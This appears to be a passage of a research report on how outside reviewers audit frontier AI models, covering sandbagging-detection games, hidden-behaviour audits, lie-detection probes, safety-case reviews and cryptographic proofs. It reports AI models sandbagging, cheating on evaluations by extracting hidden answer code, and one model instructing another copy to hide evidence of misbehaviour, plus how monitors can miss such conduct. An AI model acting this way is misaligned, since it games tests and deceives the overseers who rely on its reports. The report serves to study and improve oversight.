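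In the next phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer sharply raised its scores, which exposed it as sandbagging. The team also cleared one of the honest models, but they lost confidence in their verdict on Oak, the only model they had judged correctly before, and finished with two of the five models classified correctly. They had run out of time to train Oak on the test where it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have caught it.

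Access to the weights was of little use to the blue team until it also had permission to train the models, and even then it needed more time. The game was deliberately unfair to the blue team, because the red team built the models to fool auditors. A model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch. The game also had only one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often such reviews fail.

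In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

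| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| A second AI sets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

No white-box tool beat the best black-box ones. On one group of easier models, the white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they gave little help on harder models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent using the tools, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes ignored good evidence or failed to see what it meant. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a human specialist might have done better with the same tools. The successful black-box tools also need a more flexible interface than a chat window, so a developer would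 have to grant that access too.

Information about a model can matter more than the kind of access a reviewer has to it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques, tested on models that secretly favour one party, detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts, even when the auditors knew what triggered it. Detection rose modestly, and only when the auditors knew which party the model favoured. In practice, a reviewer would be more likely to learn that from a company's records or staff than from the model.

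### When data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested the trade-off by varying how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing power it had. In each experiment the auditor was a probe, which took in whatever was visible and gave a verdict. They used the number of adjustable values in the probe as a proxy for computing power.

They scored two of the three experiments by AUROC, the same area-under-the-curve measure that researchers used on Epic's sepsis model. Here it is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.50. If lies are rare, even a probe with a high score may flag more honest answers than lies.

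The experiment on fairness used 1,650 small classifiers. The probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, and Goyal and colleagues measured the average size of its error. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs here, because the probe is estimating a difference between two averages of those outputs.

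The experiment on manipulation used 1,500 small classifiers and a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. When the probe saw only the final answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. The substituted answers were plausible, and nothing in them revealed which input they came from.

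In this experiment, averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05. This brought the AUROC to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. The developer handed over the real internals of the wrong calculation. A developer that also faked the internals might be harder to catch.

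The experiment on lies is the most relevant to frontier AI because it used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe's task was to detect whether a model's reply was a lie. These are the average scores.

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

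Access to one layer improved the probe's score slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts. How much access helped also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give a reviewer of Mistral's model too little access.

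Those scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picked a different answer from its usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. The probe may have learned to recognise signs of the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lied without one.

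Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", giving hidden backdoors as an example. Both can be right. More queries can make up for missing internals when the outputs contain the evidence and the auditor only needs to reduce noise, as with the fairness gap, but not when someone has chosen the outputs so that they contain no evidence. Lies told by language models seem to fall between these cases. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, so they don't show how much of one resource would replace another when auditing frontier models.

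### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks, with more access than the public gets. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR didn't report having the weights or activations, so this was extensive black-box access with some outside-the-box information.

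METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

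| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far more capable than others, based partly on the general trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's assurance.

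Access to the weights would not have solved the problem by itself. METR needed to know how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating, and the obvious way to find out is to write tasks that are harder to cheat on. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

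The outside-the-box information was more useful. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, but warned that if later models appeared to behave better, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a normal test before release could not rule that out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

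### What can go wrong when a developer gives access

RUSI's access–risk matrix rates most combinations of eight types of access and eight security risks as high, medium or low. These are four of its rows and five of its columns. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

| Access | Theft of the model | Copying from knowledge of how it was built | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
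|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, known incidents and expert workshops, and call them indicative. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how dangerous outside access looks. However, the report argues for controlled access rather than blanket restrictions.

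The clearest example of a leak that Hurel and colleagues give is Meta's LLaMA. In early 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and somebody soon put the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Other examples have less to do with reviewers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models' abilities by sending huge numbers of queries and training on the answers. That would have needed only API access, which millions of customers already have, so giving it to a handful of reviewers would add little to the risk. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that not all their examples come from outside reviews, and they describe no case of a contracted safety reviewer stealing a model.

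The sharpest disagreement is about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. The risk probably depends more on how the developer provides access than on what the access is called. If the reviewer fine-tunes a separate copy that never leaves the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, tampering can't reach the public. The reviewer could still misuse a copy that lacks safeguards, or learn techniques that would help an attacker.

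Many of the proposed protections come from other industries. Companies considering a merger examine confidential material in clean rooms, which are isolated places or computer systems. They also use clean teams, whose members see the material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest both for AI audits, along with splitting the work so that no auditor sees everything. A developer can also stage access, giving each reviewer only what the current task needs and setting accounts to expire automatically. For white-box work, reviewers can query activations through an API while the weights stay where they are. Secure enclaves, a form of protected hardware, might eventually let both sides keep their information secret.

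Some of these protections conflict with the review. Hurel and colleagues want developers to look for suspicious patterns in reviewers' queries, in case someone is trying to copy the model. Brundage and colleagues want a test environment the developer can't observe, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to pass the test. A neutral party could hold the logs and open them only if there was evidence of copying, but both sides would have to trust that party.

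### How much access Tern's reviewer needs

The first premise of Tern's argument is that the architecture forces multi-step reasoning into text, and Tern's assurance is that the model has 100 layers and no loop. With AL1 access, a reviewer could ask the model to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. If it reliably solved problems that needed 500 strictly sequential steps, the assurance would be false. In practice it is hard to be sure that a problem needs 500 steps, because the model may have found a shortcut or memorised the answer. If the model failed, it might be unable to do that many steps without writing them out, or it might be bad at the problems or sandbagging.

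AL2 would help a little. Word probabilities can reveal how wide a model is (how many numbers each layer passes to the next), but width doesn't show how many times the calculation goes through the layers. Fine-tuning might be more useful, because the reviewer could train the model to do longer and longer calculations silently and see where it stopped improving. A limit near 100 steps would be some evidence against a loop, though poor training could produce the same limit.

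Whether a reviewer with AL3 access could tell that a model loops depends on which definition of AL3 is used. Charnock and colleagues' version provides the activations but doesn't list a description of the model's architecture. If Tern's interface returned only the activations from the last pass, a model that looped ten times would look like one that didn't loop. RUSI's version includes the architecture and weights, so the reviewer could run the model and count the passes.

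To check whether a system contains a loop, a reviewer may need only a few pages of the code that runs the model, where a loop would appear. Those pages are more useful for this purpose than months of API access. An engineer in a clean room could probably find the loop in an afternoon, without access to the weights or training data.

Tern would still have to show that the code in the clean room is the code serving its customers. Brundage and colleagues include a partial check at AAL-2, in which auditors compare the statistical pattern of the audited model's answers with that of the public model's. This should catch a careless substitution, but it might miss a looped model that Tern had trained to imitate an ordinary one, as the red team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model.

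## Reviewing the safety argument instead of the system

An engineer who finds no loop in Tern's code has checked one premise of the company's safety case. A reviewer can separately examine whether the three premises, if all true, would establish that Tern's model cannot carry out a long hidden plan. This requires reading Tern's argument, but little or no access to the model.

### Checking a developer's work

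Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the model with different methods from the developer's, as METR does when it measures time horizons.

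Confirmatory work takes three forms, and each can miss something.

| Form | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs the developer's tests again on a nearly identical model, with the same prompts and scoring | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Methodology review | Asks whether the tests measure what matters (for example, whether questions about pathogens show an ability to make a weapon or just a knowledge of microbiology) | Mistakes in running the tests |
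| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from the test results to the safety conclusion | Safeguards that work worse in practice than on paper |

In 2025, OpenAI arranged a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. Anyone would then be able to fine-tune the model for biological or computer attacks, so OpenAI did this itself first to see how dangerous the result could be. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so the company asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods and results instead. Over several weeks, it gave them records of test runs and details of the fine-tuning. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

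The obstacle there was cost rather than secrecy. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could check OpenAI's result. Nobody outside the developer can do that for a closed model. Reviewers can notice that the test method was too weak, but they have to trust that the records they receive are complete.

### Taking Tern's safety case apart

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a holistic review of an AI safety case. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical engineering. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers, so the paper is partly a demonstration of his own method. Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change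 the conclusion.

The reviewer starts with the top claim, "The model cannot carry out a long hidden plan." This doesn't specify which version of the model Tern means, what tools and memory that version has, what counts as a long plan, or how long the claim will hold. A checkable version might be "For the next six months, version 4 of the model, with the tools customers have now, cannot complete a harmful plan of more than 1,000 dependent steps before Tern's staff notice."

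The sub-claims under the top claim are Tern's premises about architecture, training and staff. The reviewer then looks for the warrant, which is the reason the sub-claims, if all true, would make the top claim true. Developers often leave it unwritten. Tern's warrant seems to be that nobody can carry out a plan of 1,000 steps without reasoning through 1,000 steps, and that this reasoning would have to appear in text that staff read.

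But the model might have learned a harmful routine in training and follow it out of habit, one short step at a time, without working out the whole plan. It might also find a finished plan on a web page. In either case, all three of Tern's premises could be true and the top claim still false. A reviewer can find this gap from the text of the argument alone.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would break a step in the safety argument. The reviewer goes through the whole argument looking for defeaters and asks what evidence would rule out each one.

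| Part of Tern's case | Possible defeater | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | The model follows a routine it learned in training | Copies that Tern has deliberately trained to do this, to see whether staff notice |
| Architecture | The model loops through its layers | The code that runs the model |
| Training | A grader scored the reasoning text | Training code and logs |
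| Staff | The model spreads its plan over many conversations and stores it in a memory file | Planted plans spread out in the same way |

Next the reviewer weighs the evidence. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, the question is how much more likely E would be if C were true than if it were false:

P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)

This is the likelihood ratio. The odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 means the evidence barely changes the odds.

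Suppose Tern plants 20 fake plans and its staff notice all of them. If staff generally notice 95% of such plans, the chance of this result is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they notice only 80%, the chance is about 1%. The result favours the higher figure by about 31 to 1. By contrast, 1,000 conversations with clear and harmless-looking reasoning provide very little evidence about Tern's training premise, because an honest model and a model that had learned to write reassuring text would both produce them.

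Even the ratio of 31 applies only to plans that Tern's own staff invented, and a real plan may be harder to spot. Barrett and colleagues tried putting numbers on evidence in this way. The exercise made them think harder, but the figures were not directly useful. They reported their judgements in words instead, because the numbers were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

Some doubt will remain at the end. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer can leave a defeater unresolved only if someone has assessed the risk and reported it to the decision-makers, and they have accepted it. So Tern can't just write that it considers a learned routine unlikely.

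The reviewer may also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is unsafe. This helps guard against confirmation bias, which contributed to the failure of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Its engineers widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

### Reviewing DeepMind's case from outside

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

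1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these.
3. So the model could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

The simplified argument is that harm requires both S and A, the model does not have both, and therefore there is no harm. This logic is valid, so the conclusion is only as well supported as the two premises.

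Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months, working from DeepMind's paper and other public documents. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

Many of the concerns were about what the claim covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion in a single incident. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the tested system was the language model alone or also included its tools, memory and safeguards. They drew up their own model of the system with eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested only the language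 model.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind supported this premise by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but offered little more than a short analogy with employees. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

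The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to DeepMind's claim. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses were less than half of the reviewers' threshold. Neither case involved a saboteur, who would also have to make a harmful change look innocent. But a saboteur might need to get only one change past an ordinary review, which probably takes less skill than DeepMind assumed.

The reviewers found moderate support in the test results for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim the safety case depended on, that the model lacked those abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but the company would be working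 to increase situational awareness during that time because it also makes models more useful.

Because the reviewers had so little contact with DeepMind, it may have answers to some of these criticisms that they did not hear. They never established whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may have been too strict. They found no list of hazards or description of the system and could not tell whether DeepMind had none or had not published them, so they spent time making their own. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early on and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

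Their review is still good evidence that reviewing a safety argument from outside can be worthwhile. The team noticed many of the problems on a first reading, and confidential material would not make an undefined top claim precise. Such material would have mattered more for reviewing the safeguards and the test results.

### What confidential material added

METR had much more information when it reviewed three of Anthropic's risk arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by putting weaknesses into Anthropic's code. The third review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026),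 examined whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public material | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, earlier evidence on the model's autonomy, staff interviews | Unredacted report with five passages the public could not see, draft internal review | Survey questions, some results of internal monitoring, an internal review, material from March |
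| Questions | A checklist, then five topics in more detail | More than two dozen | Correspondence, largely about a staff survey |
| METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | Agreed that it was very low, but not on the evidence Anthropic gave |
| Issues between the first and last versions | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor removed | 1 significant and 1 minor removed |

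METR's main disagreement in 2025 concerned a gap like the one in Tern's warrant. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason in words about a bad motive. It could have learned, as a kind of instinct, to act on the motive and keep it out of its reasoning text. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because of the model's limited abilities.

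By March 2026 METR had become "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. The model could probably recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR also listed misconduct that the tests had not caught, including cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

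Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and increased another. Anthropic had scanned for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. A basic human check of those tasks reassured METR, which downgraded its objection. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered mistakes.

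The public can't follow all of METR's reasoning, because in a few places METR marks an objection as resolved by private correspondence without giving the information that resolved it.

The staff survey best shows what persistent questioning can find. Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could. But five had at first given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic had then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR wrote in March that all five had changed their answers, but reported in May that one had never directly answered the question.

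After Anthropic shared the survey questions, METR noticed that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the result would still have been none out of 16. Employees also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, which may have influenced their answers.

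METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Public use can't support a decision to release a model, because it happens after the release. METR's criticism of the evidence therefore matters more than its agreement with the conclusion when judging whether Anthropic's case justified releasing Opus 4.6.

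For both 2026 reviews, METR published one version about the report it first received and another about the expected revision. It recommends the first version to readers of the sabotage review. This seems wise, because someone who read only the second would not know how many problems the developer had missed.

Outside review of these reports is not yet routine. Anthropic has committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking it, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but had not. METR has since tried other approaches, including a pilot with four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and an assessment inside Anthropic that it published in November 2026.

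### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

METR could read Anthropic's survey questions, but it had to take the company's word for much else. It had faced the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR tested the model for three weeks and asked OpenAI to respond to an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that had to be true for METR's results to mean what they seemed to mean. OpenAI summarised some of its answers in the system card, its published document on the model's safety.

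| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | Its abilities were in line with the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning text was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
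| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | They knew of nothing that directly contradicted the results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve them |

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities or sabotage AI development, or to survive and copy itself outside human control. It expected this to hold after a modest further improvement.

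The conclusion about misleading researchers depended most on OpenAI's answers. METR used an AI monitor to read the reasoning text from 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But if GPT-5 had learned in training to keep thoughts about sandbagging out of its reasoning text, this result would be very weak evidence that it wasn't sandbagging. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests, but thought this unlikely for GPT-5, partly because of the background information from OpenAI.

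The conclusions about research speed and survival had more independent support because METR had measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, far below what it thought those dangers would require. But that figure would have been too low if an undisclosed technique greatly improved the model's performance. The forecast about later models also relied on OpenAI's statement that GPT-5's abilities were in line with the growth in compute.

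METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. In November 2025, METR used a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. The new list also included statements that OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it had not independently verified any of the statements and had assumed they were true for the assessment.

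### How much an assurance is worth

Suppose a developer would certainly make such a statement if it were true, and would make it with probability q if it were false. A reviewer who hears the statement should then multiply the odds that it is true by the likelihood ratio, 1/q. If q is 0.1, a reviewer who was 50% confident that the statement was true should become about 91% confident. If q is 0.5, the reviewer should become only about 67% confident.

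Lies are only part of q, because an honest developer can be wrong about its own system. In its checklist answers to METR in 2025, Anthropic said it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. A reviewer who accepted the first answer would have been wrong about the main evidence for monitoring the model. The episode suggests that Anthropic answered in good faith, but also that q was not close to zero.

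A reviewer can reduce q by interviewing several people, which makes a false answer more likely to be exposed. METR got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If each interview had a 30% chance of exposing a false answer, the chance of missing it would be 70% after one interview and about 6% after eight. This assumes that the employees know the facts independently. If all eight heard the same wrong account from the same manager, interviewing them may be no better than interviewing one.

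Internal documents can be better evidence than interviews, especially if staff wrote them before anyone planned a review. A reviewer should ask for the documents themselves where possible. In the May 2026 review, METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees.

A contract or law that penalised false answers would give the company more reason not to lie, but an outside reviewer may not be able to enforce much on its own. METR takes no payment for this work, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, so it might struggle to show a court what it had lost because of a false answer. It would also be hard to prove that a statement such as "There is no known evidence that would contradict the results" was false, because it is false only if somebody at the company knew of such evidence.

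Finally, a false statement may be exposed later. An employee may leave and talk, or the developer may correct itself, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that graders had accidentally seen some models' reasoning text during training. But people can contradict a statement only if they know the developer made it. Sato, a METR employee, confirmed that METR had removed further details and specific language about the checklist from its public GPT-5 report. METR published the full list of assumptions it put to Anthropic, but not Anthropic's answers. It asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the answers, which takes little effort and would let any of them dispute an answer they knew to be false.

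Reviewers have reason to accept a developer's assurances because they would often know nothing otherwise. Only the developer knows whether it has an unreleased tool that doubles a model's performance, and a direct question forces it to disclose the tool, refuse to answer or lie. The question may also prompt the company to look for mistakes, as it did at Anthropic. Financial auditors collect written statements from a company's managers for similar reasons. Under ISA 580, the international standard for these statements, they are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own.

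The case against relying on a developer's assurances is that they are weakest where a reviewer most needs them, because a developer with something serious to hide has the strongest reason to answer falsely and knows which answer the reviewer hopes for. Ten reassuring answers from the same company are also not ten independent pieces of evidence. And people tend to drop the condition that the assurances are true when they repeat the result, so "The risk is low if OpenAI's statements are true" easily becomes "METR found that the risk is low."

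It seems reasonable to accept assurances from a developer with a decent record when the possible harm is limited, as long as the reviewer states that the conclusion depends on them. If a model could cause a catastrophe, the reviewer should treat an unchecked assurance as an unresolved defeater.

METR's checklist for Anthropic included the assumption that the model does not do an especially large amount of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. Tern could confirm this even if its model made ten passes through its layers for each piece of text, by deciding that ten was not especially many. The reviewer should instead ask for a statement with a number in it, such as "Every version we have served since March makes one pass through 100 layers for each piece of text", because one engineer or one line of code could prove it false.

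## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about a hidden model

A line of code can disprove Tern's statement about its layers only if it comes from the program that serves Tern's customers. A reviewer who reads a confidential design therefore also has to check whether it is the design in use. British reviewers of telecoms equipment could not do this for years, even though they had far more access than most AI reviewers get.

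### Huawei's source code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in 2010 under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed high-level government security clearance. They could read Huawei's source code. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

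A telephone network runs binaries, the machine-readable files that software tools build from source code. A reviewer can link a binary to its source code by building the source again and checking that the result is equivalent to the binary in the network.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) couldn't match the code it reviewed to the deployed software at any useful scale. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported that nobody could be confident that the code HCSEC had examined was the code behind the binaries in British networks. Huawei had supplied four products for the comparison, and reviewers had managed a repeatable build of one. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that weren't in use.

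The cause seems to have been untidy engineering. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, components with the same version number differed significantly, and some tools could produce different output from the same source. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found.

By the end of 2020 Huawei had provided eight product builds that reviewers could easily link to their source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei also promised to do the same for every network product it sold in Britain from that December. Reviewers could therefore be more sure that they were reading the right code, but the board found no overall improvement that year in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security.

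Reviewers of an AI system have to match both the program and the weights it uses. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator can't normally confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer serves.

### A fingerprint of the weights

A developer can fix the identity of its weights without showing them to anyone by publishing a commitment, which works like a fingerprint. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one weight changes the whole string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. The developer publishes

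c = H(W, r)

where H is the hash function, W the weights and r a random number that stops outsiders from testing guesses about W. If Tern publishes c on Monday, it can't present different weights on Friday and say that they are Monday's.

The commitment doesn't show that a particular answer came from those weights. For this the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is:

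"I know weights W and a number r that give the fingerprint c, and program F, using W on input x, gives output y."

The checker knows c, F, x and y but never sees W or r.

Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose Tern says that A × B = C. The checker can pick a random column of numbers, v, and test whether

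A(Bv) = Cv.

For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion for multiplying A and B in the ordinary way. If the checker draws each number in v from q possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/q, which is one in a billion when q is a billion.

In this example the checker can see the matrices. A zero-knowledge system makes similar random checks on hidden numbers, roughly as follows.

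1. Engineers express F as a long list of simple equations.
2. The developer runs the model and commits to the intermediate values as well as the weights.
3. A hash of these commitments determines the random checks, so the developer can't choose its values to suit them.
4. The developer answers the checks with numbers that it has masked with random noise, in a way that leaves the equations intact. The answers form a file that anyone can check later.

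### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether Tern's model can do long calculations without writing them out, and has 500 problems for testing this.

1. Tern commits to its weights by publishing c.
2. The reviewer chooses the problems, along with the random numbers that the model will use to pick its words.
3. Tern runs the model on the problems.
4. Tern proves that the committed weights produced the replies, and that an agreed marking program gave them a score of 12 out of 500.
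5. The reviewer, or anyone else, checks the proof.

Tern has to commit to its weights before it sees the problems, because otherwise it could train a special set of weights to do badly on them. If it chose the random numbers itself, it could run the test a thousand times and prove only the result it liked best. It might also pass off another model's text as its own model's, because a language model gives almost every word some small probability, and Tern could pick random numbers that select the words in that text.

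The checker learns that the score is right for these weights, this program and these problems, but not what the weights are, whether the problems really need long calculations, or which model Tern's customers use. To settle the last point, Tern would have to supply proofs for its replies to customers against the same c. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) write in *AudiFair* that earlier cryptographic audits of fairness either let some dishonest providers pass or needed continuous checks during real use. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examine the gap between what such audits assume and how people use them in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*.

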